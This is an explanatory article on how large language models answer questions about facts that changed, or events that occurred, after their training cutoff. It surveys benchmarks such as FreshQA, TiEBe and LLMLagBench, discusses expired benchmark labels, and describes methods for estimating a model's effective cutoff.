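# Questions about events after a language model's training cutoff

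## What a training cutoff is and which questions it affects

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text. The text it learns from includes little or nothing written after a certain date, called its training cutoff. Every model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude has one. People keep asking the model questions for months or years after the cutoff, and some of those questions concern things that have changed or happened since. The model usually answers anyway. Often the question reads exactly like questions in the training text, so its wording doesn't show that the answer the model learned is out of date.

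A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. The developer gathers a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, and has the model guess each next word from the words before it. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the right word becomes slightly more likely. The model learns who governs Pennsylvania because many pages mention the office and the name together, not because someone enters the fact in a record. It learns nothing from text published after the developer stops collecting.

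Developers can continue training a finished model on newer text. But *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) notes that major updates are rare because updating a large model is impractical and risks "catastrophic forgetting", where new material damages what the model had already learned. A released model therefore usually keeps its cutoff until a successor replaces it.

The declared cutoff is the date that a developer publishes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the reference page for a model released on 1 September 2026, gives June 2026, so the model was at least two months behind on its first day. The page defines this "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and lists the end of the training data separately. The two dates are the same for Fable 5.1, but the older Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February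 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of its training data in July 2025. A model's knowledge becomes sparser before the training data ends, so researchers also measure an effective cutoff, the date at which its answers become less accurate.

### Facts as functions of time

A model with a training cutoff of September 2022, such as Meta's Llama 2, may give an outdated answer when asked who governs Pennsylvania. Tom Wolf held the office from 20 January 2015 until 17 January 2023, when Josh Shapiro succeeded him. WPSU's *Pa. Gov. Shapiro wins second term against GOP challenger, state Treasurer Garrity* (2026) reported that Shapiro won a second term on 3 November 2026, so he is still the correct answer.

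Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, describe such cases by treating a fact as a function of time. A fact is a subject paired with a relation, here Pennsylvania and "head of government", and the function a(t) gives the correct answer at time t. It stays constant over an interval and then jumps:

- a(t) = Tom Wolf, for 20 January 2015 ≤ t < 17 January 2023
- a(t) = Josh Shapiro, from 17 January 2023 to the present

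Let a(t) be the correct answer to a question at time t. A model with cutoff c can at best have learned a(t) up to c. For that model, the fact has changed if the answer now differs from the answer at the cutoff, that is, if a(c) ≠ a(now). Whether a fact has changed therefore depends on the model's cutoff as well as on events. For example, the governor of Pennsylvania has not changed for a model with a June 2024 cutoff.

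It also compares only the answer at the cutoff with the answer when the question is asked. The 2026 election could have made "Shapiro" wrong but didn't, so a model from 2024 still gives the right name even though it has no text about the campaign. A wrong answer can also become right again. Bob Iger returned as chief executive of Disney on 20 November 2022, and the answer from a model whose text ended during his earlier tenure became correct again that day without any change to the model's weights.

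Some facts hardly ever change. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* that many facts "come with an expiration date". They contrasted the governor of Alaska with its capital, which is unlikely to move within twenty years. Facts of a kind that can change are called mutable, and the others are called evergreen.

### Why the model keeps answering

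Llama 2's weights did not change in response to Josh Shapiro succeeding Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania on 17 January 2023. They associate the office with Wolf as strongly today as when training ended, and the model has no clock it could use to check whether that association is out of date.

Training also doesn't attach reliable dates to what the model learns. As Dhingra and colleagues noted, developers generally feed in text without its timestamp, so a model is trained on both "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "LeBron James plays for the Lakers" with no sign of which is newer. As a result, a model's answers can lag behind even its own cutoff. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 20,148 questions that each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, scoring them against the correct answers for each year. Llama 2 did best against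 the answers for 2019, three years before its cutoff. It had learned at least some of the newer facts, because a little further training on question-and-answer pairs that it already sometimes got right raised its score on 2022 answers by up to 62%.

The lag makes sense given how much text there was about each governor. A model whose training text ended in March 2023 would have been trained on two months of writing about Governor Shapiro and eight years of writing about Governor Wolf.

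Including today's date in a model's instructions only partly helps. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gave models fragments such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the next word was in the past tense or in the present or future. The year at which the tense changes is a kind of implicit present. Across 13 models fresh from their main training, it fell, on average, within ten months of the end of the training data. When the prompt stated a different year, the models gave that year in 94.6% of cases when asked what year it was, but the change in tense moved to that year in only 1.7%.

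Choosing a verb tense is very different from naming a governor, and two further tests by the same group, which used facts instead of grammar, did not yield a clear year. Still, the result suggests that a model can repeat today's date correctly while much of its behaviour still reflects the period of its training text.

Developers can put a date and a training cutoff in the system prompt, the text that precedes whatever the user types, but this information may also be wrong. In the OpenAI developer forum post *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4's hidden system prompt gave its cutoff as June 2024, while the documentation gives 31 August 2025.

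A web search can supply information that the weights lack, and OpenAI tells developers how to give current information to models with a knowledge cutoff. But something has to trigger the search, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that even a model with a search tool may treat a time-sensitive question as an ordinary one.

### Four kinds of question

A training cutoff affects two groups of questions. A changed-fact question is about a familiar subject, but its correct answer has changed since the cutoff. A new-event question is about something that first happened after the cutoff. Each group splits further by what the question's wording shows.

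| Kind of question | Example, for a model with a September 2022 cutoff | Correct answer | What looks unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed fact, no date | Who is the governor of Pennsylvania? | Josh Shapiro | Nothing |
| Changed fact, with a year | Who was the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024? | Josh Shapiro | At most the year |
| New event, familiar words | By how many points did Josh Shapiro beat Doug Mastriano? | About 15 | Nothing |
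| New event, unseen name | When did Anthropic release Claude Fable 5.1? | 1 September 2026 | The name |

Undated questions about facts that have changed since the cutoff are the hardest to recognise from their wording. People typed the same question in 2016 and in 2021, when "Tom Wolf" was the correct answer. The changed fact may also be something the user doesn't ask about directly. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for intervention. The question didn't mention an office-holder or use a word like "current". The model relied on older, laxer American standards, and its answer included no caveat about them, although the European Union had adopted 15 micrograms per decilitre as its limit in February 2024, after the model's cutoff.

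When a question includes a year, the model has to recall the answer for that year. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the correct answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They ran a model on two prompts that differed only in the year and copied its internal state at the player's name from one run into the other. This made the answer for the copied year more likely and the competing answer less likely, but hardly changed the probabilities of clubs from other years. So the model uses the year to select among answers it has stored. The experiment covered four models, the years 2010 to 2020, and only questions the models answered correctly.

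A model with a 2022 cutoff has no governor stored for 2024. When Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama 2 who the governor was in 2024, it answered "Wolf".

The year in a question is still a usable clue, because anyone who knows the cutoff can compare the two dates. Checking only whether the year looks unfamiliar is less reliable, since text from before September 2022 contains many references to 2024 in connection with elections, Olympic Games and climate targets. A year before the cutoff suggests that the answer will not change, as with "Who was the governor of Pennsylvania in 2018?" A question about a year in which the office changed hands has two correct answers, and both research groups left such cases out. For example, Wolf was governor for the first 16 days of 2023.

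Questions about new events can look just as ordinary. By September 2022 the parties had nominated Shapiro and Mastriano, and the training text covers their campaign but not the result of the 8 November election. The question about the margin combines names that appear in the training text. So does a question about the date Disney announced Iger's return, which was in the pool that Pęzik and colleagues reviewed.

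Only the question about Claude Fable 5.1 contains anything that would have confused a reader in 2022. Even there, only the combination would have been unfamiliar, since "Claude" and "Fable" are both old words.

### Four kinds of response

Suppose a user asks the model today who governs Pennsylvania. "Josh Shapiro" is the current answer. "Tom Wolf" is an outdated answer, because it used to be correct. "Doug Mastriano" would be a fabricated answer, because he has never held the office, even if training data about his campaign makes the name plausible. "I don't know" is an abstention.

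Elbadry's group further divides outdated answers into those naming a holder who was still in place at the cutoff, such as Wolf, and those naming a holder who had already left by then. Their example of the second kind is Llama 2 naming Thomas Tuchel as coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain, a job he had lost well before September 2022. The same model named Toshiba as the owner of the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, when the owner was Sharp. An outdated answer therefore does not prove that the question is about something after the cutoff.

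The split between outdated and fabricated answers depends heavily on the model and the questions. Elbadry and colleagues asked six small models 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, company chairs and owners. Where the fact had changed, Llama 2 gave 355 outdated answers and 864 fabricated ones. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with a June 2024 cutoff, gave 127 outdated answers and 135 fabricated ones. Many of the questions concerned obscure posts, such as the coach of the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, and a small model may never have learned any name for these.

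*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) sorts replies into nearly the same categories but reports the opposite pattern in medicine, with GPT-5's errors far more likely to be outdated than invented. GPT-5 gave the up-to-date answer to 71% of questions, an outdated one to 15%, some other wrong option to 3% and "unknown" to 2.5%. The remaining replies were invalid.

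In the same results, GPT-4o replied "unknown" to 37% of the questions and gave outdated answers to under 8%, while GPT-4.1 never replied "unknown" and gave outdated answers to 17%. But GPT-4o also gave fewer up-to-date answers, at 45% against 71%. Among replies that were either up-to-date or outdated, 14% of GPT-4o's were outdated, compared with 19% of GPT-4.1's. Abstaining therefore seems to have removed up-to-date answers nearly as readily as outdated ones, though a comparison of two different models is only loose evidence for this.

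Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Pęzik and colleagues told each model to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. On events after the last date at which each model's accuracy dropped, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the time and the small Gemma 3 4B declined 13% of the time.

Some replies do not fit neatly into one category. If asked when the boxer George Foreman died (21 March 2025), a model might reply that he is still alive, which is an outdated answer to a new-event question. A model may also give a current answer by luck, for example when a question has only two possible outcomes. The answer "as of September 2022, Tom Wolf" is true, even if it is not what the user wanted to know. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 2 to begin its answers this way, by naming the year of its latest knowledge on the matter.

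### Terms for detecting an outdated answer

A system that should catch outdated answers can examine the question, the answer, or what happens inside the model in between.

A language model represents a text internally as a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar content tend to have similar embeddings. A novelty detector, also called an out-of-distribution detector, scores how much an input differs from the training data, often by measuring how far the input's embedding is from those of known texts.

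A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For example, it may give "Tom" a probability of 0.9 after "The governor of Pennsylvania is". That probability reflects how the training text would continue the sentence, so it can be high even if the governor has since changed.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a question and producing an answer. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from these activations, such as whether the fact being asked about has changed since the cutoff. Researchers train the probe on examples where they know the truth, then test it on others.

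All of these methods produce a score, and the usual measure of how well a score separates two groups is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a detector gives two outdated answers scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three current answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The 0.8 is higher than all three current scores, and the 0.4 is higher than two of them. The detector therefore correctly orders five of the six pairs of one outdated and one current answer, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

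AUROC measures only ranking. To act on the scores, someone has to choose a threshold. In this example, a threshold of 0.5 would flag one of the current answers and miss one of the two outdated answers.

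## Benchmarks of changing facts and recent events

A benchmark is a set of questions with reference answers, often called gold labels, that researchers use to compare models. Most benchmarks of factual knowledge are static, which means that researchers write the questions and answers once and reuse them for years. Static benchmarks measure outdated answers poorly because their gold labels go out of date too. Some researchers therefore revise the answers to the same questions as the world changes, which mostly tests changed facts. Others keep writing new questions from the news, which mostly tests new events.

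### FreshQA

The best-known benchmark with fixed questions and changing answers is FreshQA, which Vu, Iyyer and colleagues introduced in *FreshLLMs* (2023). It has 600 questions, written by researchers and paid freelancers to resemble what a person might type into a search engine. They fall into four classes, which started out equal in size:

- **Never-changing:** the answer almost never changes, as with the breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping.
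- **Slow-changing:** the answer typically changes over several years, as with the number of vehicle models Tesla offers.
- **Fast-changing:** the answer typically changes within a year or less, as with Brad Pitt's most recent film.
- **False-premise:** the question assumes something untrue, and a correct answer has to point this out. One asks in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play.

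A question can move between classes. For example, "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" has a false premise while he is unmarried, but would become fast-changing if he remarried. The group left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. For each question, the writers noted the year the answer last changed.

Vu and colleagues graded every response in two ways. Under relaxed scoring, only the main answer has to be correct, and outdated or invented details are allowed if they don't affect it. Under strict scoring, every claim in the response must be true and current. Both methods give credit only for a definite answer. If a model adds that its information dates from September 2021, the answer passes strict scoring only when the fact has clearly not changed since.

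In its first tests, on 26 April 2023, the group evaluated models ranging from 770 million to 540 billion parameters. None scored above 32.0% under Strict scoring or 46.4% under Relaxed. On fast-changing questions, larger models were not reliably more accurate. A larger model usually recalls more of its training text, but that doesn't help if the text does not contain the answer.

The same paper tested a remedy called FreshPrompt. A program sends the question to Google Search, sorts the results from oldest to newest and places them in the model's prompt. It also adds five worked examples of how to reason from such results to an up-to-date answer. The model's weights stay the same. GPT-4 improved in every class under Strict scoring:

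| FreshQA class, April 2023 | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with FreshPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | 64.3% | 94.4% |
| Slow-changing | 4.0% | 77.6% |
| Fast-changing | 12.0% | 59.2% |
| False-premise | 33.9% | 71.0% |
| All | 28.6% | 75.6% |

The amount of evidence affected accuracy most. GPT-4 scored 61.4% overall with one search result and 77.6% with fifteen. Google Search alone scored 39.6% when its answer box, or the top snippet if there was no box, was taken as the answer. Even with FreshPrompt, GPT-4 got about four in ten fast-changing questions wrong.

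Newer models do far better without search. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) ran several of them offline on a recent version of FreshQA. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% overall, about as high as GPT-4 with search results in 2023, though the correct answers and the grading differed. On the fast-changing questions, GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 47.4%.

The latest results are from October 2026. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used 49 FreshQA questions that have fast-changing answers and need more than one step of reasoning. GPT-5.4 answered 69.4% correctly without search and 85.7% with it. Search raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 42.9% to 79.6%.

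These results also don't consistently show flat scaling. Without search, Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters scored 26.5%, 34.7% and 40.8%. But the newer Qwen3.8, with only 27 billion, scored 44.9%. More recent training text may matter more than size here, though Qwen3.8 beat the largest Qwen3 model by only two questions out of 49.

Search also introduces errors. Hu and colleagues traced the failures of the two leading systems on these questions and on similar ones from two other benchmarks. Most often, the model had found a page with the answer but was misled by other pages that contradicted it. In a controlled test on all 144 questions, GPT-5.4 mini scored 70.8% when it received only the pages with the right answer. Adding outdated pages lowered the score to 64.6%, and also adding pages that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead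 of the world, lowered it to 55.6%. Outdated information is therefore a fairly modest problem when a model can read dated pages side by side, but it is harder to deal with in the weights, where it is undated.

### "Fast-changing" does not mean "changed since the cutoff"

FreshQA's classes describe how frequently an answer tends to change, which often doesn't indicate whether it has changed since a particular model's cutoff.

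Vu and colleagues discuss the fast-changing question of which show most recently won the Emmy for Outstanding Drama Series. *Succession* won in September 2020, *The Crown* in September 2021 and *Succession* again in September 2022. If someone asks in October 2023, the correct answer is *Succession*.

A model whose training text ends in June 2021 has learned the answer "*Succession*". In the notation introduced earlier, a(c) = a(now), so the fact has not changed for this model and its answer is correct. A model whose text ends in December 2021 has learned "*The Crown*", so for this model the fact has changed and its answer is outdated. The question is fast-changing in both cases, but only the model with the more recent knowledge gets it wrong.

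One slow-changing question is which team holds the record for the largest deficit overcome to win an NFL game. The Buffalo Bills had held it for almost thirty years when the Minnesota Vikings broke it on 17 December 2022. Both models would wrongly name the Bills, so the model with the June 2021 cutoff would miss this question even though the fast-changing one is safe for it.

In FreshQA's 2023 results, scores differed much more clearly by the date of the knowledge a question involved than by how fast its answer changed. GPT-4 scored 4.0% on slow-changing questions and 12.0% on fast-changing ones, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 15.2% and 4.0%. Excluding questions with false premises, GPT-4 scored 58.2% on questions that involved knowledge from before 2022 and 8.1% on those that involved later knowledge. GPT-3.5 scored 61.0% and 5.1%. The pre-2022 group probably contains most of the never-changing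 questions, so the date may not explain the whole gap.

The rate of change is still useful because it indicates how likely an answer is to have expired after a given time, although it can't establish whether a particular record was broken last week. Other datasets label it differently. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) uses a finer scale that runs from an hour to never, EverGreenQA asks only whether an answer can change at all, and RT-QA takes into account the time that has passed.

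The distinction also helps explain why FreshQA has become easier without search. Many answers that change about once a year will still be correct a few months after a model's cutoff. GPT-4's declared cutoff was already 19 months old in April 2023, and a more recently trained model will have missed fewer changes. Zhang and colleagues add that many FreshQA answers change slowly and predictably, so a strong model can often remember them or work them out. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that a model handles facts that have changed since its cutoff better.

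### Questions written from the news

The alternative is to write questions about events with known dates. An early example is StreamingQA (2022), which contains about 36,800 questions tied to 14 years of dated news articles. Researchers can train a model on text up to some date and then use StreamingQA to test it on what came next. It was not updated after publication.

RealTimeQA, also from 2022, added about 30 new questions a week from news quizzes at outlets such as CNN. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that the best systems with search scored roughly 60% at first and in the low 80s by 2024. In the same study, six chatbots received 150 new questions about the news each day for 14 days. They averaged 88.1%, and the best reached about 95%. AIMS's *RealTime QA* page, in a Stanford collection of test results, now marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning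 that scores are too high to distinguish between good models.

#### TiEBe

Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) built *TiEBe* from Wikipedia's year pages, such as "2019 in Brazil", which list notable events and cite sources for them. They collected events from 2015 to April 2025 for 22 countries and the world as a whole. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then wrote questions from the cited articles. *TiEBe* contains 23,446 question-answer pairs, of which 17,370 are in English and 6,076 are translations into local languages.

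DeepSeek-V3 was instructed to use the past tense and to avoid anything that keeps changing, such as a current death toll. TiEBe therefore tests knowledge of events and covers very few facts that have changed. For example, a question about who won a certain election in 2024 has no earlier correct answer for a model to repeat.

Every event in the benchmark has a date, so the results can show which periods a model knows less about. Almeida and colleagues tested nine models with declared cutoffs between 2023 and August 2024. Accuracy was fairly level across 2015–2017, 2018–2020 and 2021–2022, but lower for 2023–2025. Most models also refused to answer questions about that last period much more often. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 14 points on the full set but by only 2 points on events before 2023, so most of its lead came from newer training text.

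Geography affected accuracy about as much as time did. Accuracy for 12 of the countries was at least 20 points below that for the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points. On events before 2023, which all nine models could have learned about, nine countries still had gaps of at least 20 points, and the largest was 40. Accuracy on these older events also tended to be higher for countries with larger economies, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly). A wrong answer about an event in the Democratic Republic of Congo, one of the countries with the weakest results, is therefore poor evidence that the event happened after the cutoff, because the model may never have learned about it even if it happened before.

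#### Daily Oracle

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) introduces Daily Oracle, a benchmark of prediction questions made from each day's news. A program picks six articles a day, and language models write true/false and multiple-choice questions that the articles answer. One question is what the starting price of Google's Pixel 8a phone will be as of May 2024. An automatic filter scores each question from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, including whether anyone could have known the answer before the article appeared, and keeps those that score at least 13 out of 14. The published experiments use 31,510 questions from January 2020 to December 2024.

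All of these questions are worded as forecasts, but a model only has to predict the answers to those about events after its training cutoff. GPT-4's cutoff was April 2023, so a question about 2021 tests its memory, while one about 2024 requires a prediction. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 70.6% for both 2020 and 2021, 66.8% for 2022, 56.4% for 2023 and 51.6% for 2024. The decline started before the cutoff and became steeper around it.

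Averaged over all the models, accuracy on true/false questions fell from 64.7% at the start of the period to 50.7% at the end, about what guessing would give. On multiple-choice questions it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%, about twice the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Dai and colleagues suggest that the wrong options, which a language model generated, may be less plausible than the right one. When the models could read the source article, their accuracy approached 90%, so most of the questions have clear answers.

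#### OKBench

*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets anyone produce a new test on any day. The program gathers articles published in the past 24 hours by nearly 30 news outlets. GPT-4.1 writes five multiple-choice questions about each article, then checks them and discards any that are vague or that mention "the article". A run yields about 2,000 questions. The set for 22 March 2025 had 2,350 questions and cost $4.21.

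Without the articles, Google's Gemma 3 scored 31.1% on that set with 1 billion parameters and 54.0% with 27 billion. Across the model families the group tested, the largest version scored 20 to 25 points higher than the smallest, compared with 40 to 50 points higher on MMLU Pro, a test of established knowledge. Li and colleagues attribute part of the gain on recent news to stories that had been running for months, about which larger models know more background. When given the right article, most models with more than about 4 billion parameters scored between 90% and 95%.

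Questions written from new articles can still be about old facts. Human reviewers rejected the question "When was George Foreman born?", which the program wrote the day after the boxer died. The group's own examples of its output include a question about the year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed, which was 1957. Reviewers approved 92% of the questions they checked, so the problem is limited, but questions about old facts raise the scores of models that have no information about the day's news.

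#### Recent events without answer options

Removing the answer options makes guessing much harder. Zhang and colleagues wrote LiveNewsBench from clusters of articles about the same event, and its questions require a short answer in the model's own words. The 200 questions in the table below, which a person checked, concern events from November and December 2025. No model had access to the internet:

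| Model, without search | FreshQA, all | FreshQA, fast-changing | LiveNewsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3% | 46.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.2% | 47.4% | 21.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.8% | 42.9% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7% | 34.4% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 61.0% | 40.9% | 10.0% |

Scores of 10% to 21.5% are still surprisingly high for events that the models should know nothing about. Zhang and colleagues read the correct answers and found that models sometimes reach them by reasoning. For example, when asked which American agency struck a Venezuelan dock that drug smugglers allegedly used, many leading models named the CIA, a sensible guess given its history of covert operations abroad. GPT-5.2 scored 90% when it used OpenAI's own search service.

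### How benchmarks age

A static benchmark can penalize a model for giving an up-to-date answer. SelfAware, released in 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India loses the point.

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is. They selected the time-sensitive questions, those about facts that can change, from five popular benchmarks. For each question, they compared the gold label, the answers of eight models, and the current fact according to a web search in July 2025. The table gives the published figures. The last two columns are percentages of the time-sensitive questions only. The final column shows how often GPT-4o mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong because it didn't match the label.

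| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated labels | GPT-4o mini current but marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 19.9% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 23.1% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 22.1% |

Two of the paper's figures for outdated labels conflict with its other results. On BoolQ, GPT-4o mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of the time-sensitive questions. This answer differed from the label on 17.1% of the questions and matched it on 60.7%. Since the matching labels were still correct, at most 39.3% of the labels can be outdated, but the paper reports 63.8%.

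The figure for Natural Questions is too low. GPT-4o mini's answer matched the current fact but not the label in 24.1% of cases, and the label but not the current fact in another 11.0%, so at least 35% of the labels are outdated. Both doubtful figures match Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against current facts on the same two benchmarks to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error.

About three or four in ten time-sensitive labels had probably expired. That estimate may be slightly high, because the web search was right in only 89.5% of the cases that people checked. The effect on a benchmark's overall score depends on how many of its questions are time-sensitive. Outdated labels lowered GPT-4o mini's score by less than half a percentage point on TriviaQA and by about 4.5 points on TruthfulQA.

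An expired label can also cause the opposite error, in which a model gets credit for an answer that is no longer true, as happened in those 11.0% of cases on Natural Questions. This error is worse for anyone studying outdated answers, because a detector trained on such labels would learn that some outdated answers are correct.

Outdated text supplied with a question makes the problem worse. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage that a model can use to find the answer. Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts 2.7 points more often than with BoolQ's labels when it was given only the questions, but 12.2 points less often when it was also given the passages.

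FreshQA's reference answers stay current only as long as people maintain them. Its makers promised on their FreshLLMs page to update the data weekly or on request. When Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers for their 2026 tests by hand, 86% of the annotation errors they found came from changes in the world. The answer had changed in 76% of all the errors, and the source page no longer supported the answer in another 10%.

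The answers to questions about dated events stay correct, but the events can be in the training data of later models. OKBench's questions from March 2025 covered events that were new to the models of that time, but they test memory in Claude Fable 5.1, which has a cutoff of June 2026. A score on such a benchmark therefore means little without the date of the questions and the model's cutoff.

### What a score without search measures

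A score without search is the share of questions that a model answers correctly from its weights alone, judged by what is true now. The model may have learned the current answer from its training text, or learned an old answer that still holds, as in the Emmy example. It may also have worked the answer out, as with the CIA, or guessed the right option. The score does not distinguish between these cases. It also does not predict how well the same model does with search. On the 49 FreshQA questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26 points below GPT-5.4 without search but only 6 points below it with search.

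Low scores are just as ambiguous, because they combine outdated answers, fabricated answers and abstentions. Separating these cases requires storing former answers along with the current one, as Elbadry and colleagues did. The main scores on FreshQA, TiEBe, Daily Oracle and OKBench measure only whether the answer was right.

The grader is often another language model with a training cutoff, so it can add errors. In TiEBe, DeepSeek-V3 disagreed with a human grader on 11.5% of 200 answers. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones to test what such graders do when the reference conflicts with what they have learned. On FreshQA, graders followed the reference most faithfully for fast-changing questions and were more likely to override it for stable facts. This is mostly reassuring for benchmarks of changing facts, but the risk that a grader will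 reject an updated reference answer is greater when the fact had stayed the same for decades before changing, as with the NFL record.

Most of these benchmarks also count refusing to answer as a failure. Under both kinds of FreshQA scoring, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as an outdated answer, even though the outdated answer is more likely to mislead someone. In 2023 GPT-4 refused to answer 60% of FreshQA's fast-changing questions, and ChatGPT refused 16%.

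TiEBe and Daily Oracle also count refusals as wrong, which can make a model that often refuses look worse than chance. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, scored 36.0% on Daily Oracle's true/false questions for 2024, where random guessing would score about 50%. It refused between 14% and 28% of questions. A model that refuses 28% and guesses randomly on the rest should score about 36%.

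Under this kind of scoring, a guess can gain a point but a refusal cannot, which gives developers who want higher scores a reason to make their models guess. LLMLagBench partly solves this by counting refusals separately, and AbstentionBench tests directly whether models decline when they should. But a refusal rate is hard to interpret by itself, because models can refuse for reasons unrelated to whether the answer has changed. Almeida and colleagues found that the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 refused unusually often even on events from before its cutoff, and that Qwen2 72B refused more often when they asked in languages other than English.

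## Whether models know where their knowledge ends

A model could know the limits of its knowledge in three ways. It could state its training cutoff correctly, refuse questions about specific events after that cutoff, or notice that an undated question such as "Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?" might have a newer answer. A model that can do one often can't do the others. For example, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, gives its cutoff as September 2021 but rarely refuses questions about 2022.

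### Measuring the effective cutoff

To check a model's stated cutoff, researchers need an independent estimate of where its knowledge ends. One way to get this estimate is to ask the model about news events in date order and find where its answers get worse.

Pęzik and colleagues built LLMLagBench to do this. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them by story, and had DeepSeek-V3 write about 8,400 candidate questions. People then selected 1,713 of these, or about seven per week. They rejected questions with predictable answers, such as when Cinco de Mayo fell in 2021, and accepted ones such as when the actor Adan Canto died.

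DeepSeek-V3 also grades how faithful each answer is to the reference answer, giving 2 for a full match, 1 for a partial match and 0 for no match. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed well with those of two people, with Cohen's kappas of 0.81 and 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

Individual scores are noisy, so the group uses an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) to find changepoints, the dates at which the average score shifts. PELT looks for the way of cutting the sequence of scores into segments that has the lowest penalised cost:

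total cost = (sum of the costs of all segments) + β × (number of changepoints)

Methods for finding shifts in an average commonly measure how poorly a segment fits by summing the squared differences between its scores and their mean. More changepoints always allow a closer fit, so the penalty β is meant to prevent a new one at every small fluctuation.

Suppose a model's scores on eight questions, in date order, are 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0. As a single segment, they have a mean of 1, and their squared deviations from it sum to 6. A cut after the fourth score gives two segments with means of 1.75 and 0.25, each with a sum of 0.75, or 1.5 in total. The cut reduces the sum by 4.5, so it is worthwhile if the penalty β is less than 4.5. The "pruning" in the algorithm's name refers to dropping candidate dates once they can no longer be part of the best solution, which keeps the algorithm fast on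 long sequences.

Many models have more than one changepoint. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these changepoints may correspond to different phases of training, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. Of the 34 models with at least one changepoint, 13 have one in February 2023, and those 13 come from nine developers. Nine developers are unlikely to have all finished a phase of training with data ending in the same month. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the web text that these developers have in common may cover later events less well. The last changepoint is therefore probably the better estimate of where a model's knowledge ends.

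#### Which month's Wikipedia a model matches

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimate the effective cutoff from the probabilities that a model assigns to existing text. They use perplexity, which for a text of N tokens w₁, …, w_N is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Text that closely resembles the training data usually has a low perplexity.

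The group collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they averaged a model's perplexity across the articles, leaving out extreme values. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J model families had their lowest perplexity on versions of Wikipedia from about March 2020. Their training data contained a copy from that month, which the makers of the dataset had deliberately included three times. RedPajama had its lowest perplexity on versions from mid-2019, even though its training data included a copy from March 2023.

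Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's training data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Much of it was from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A Common Crawl release from 2023 contains copies of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016, often on other websites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers.

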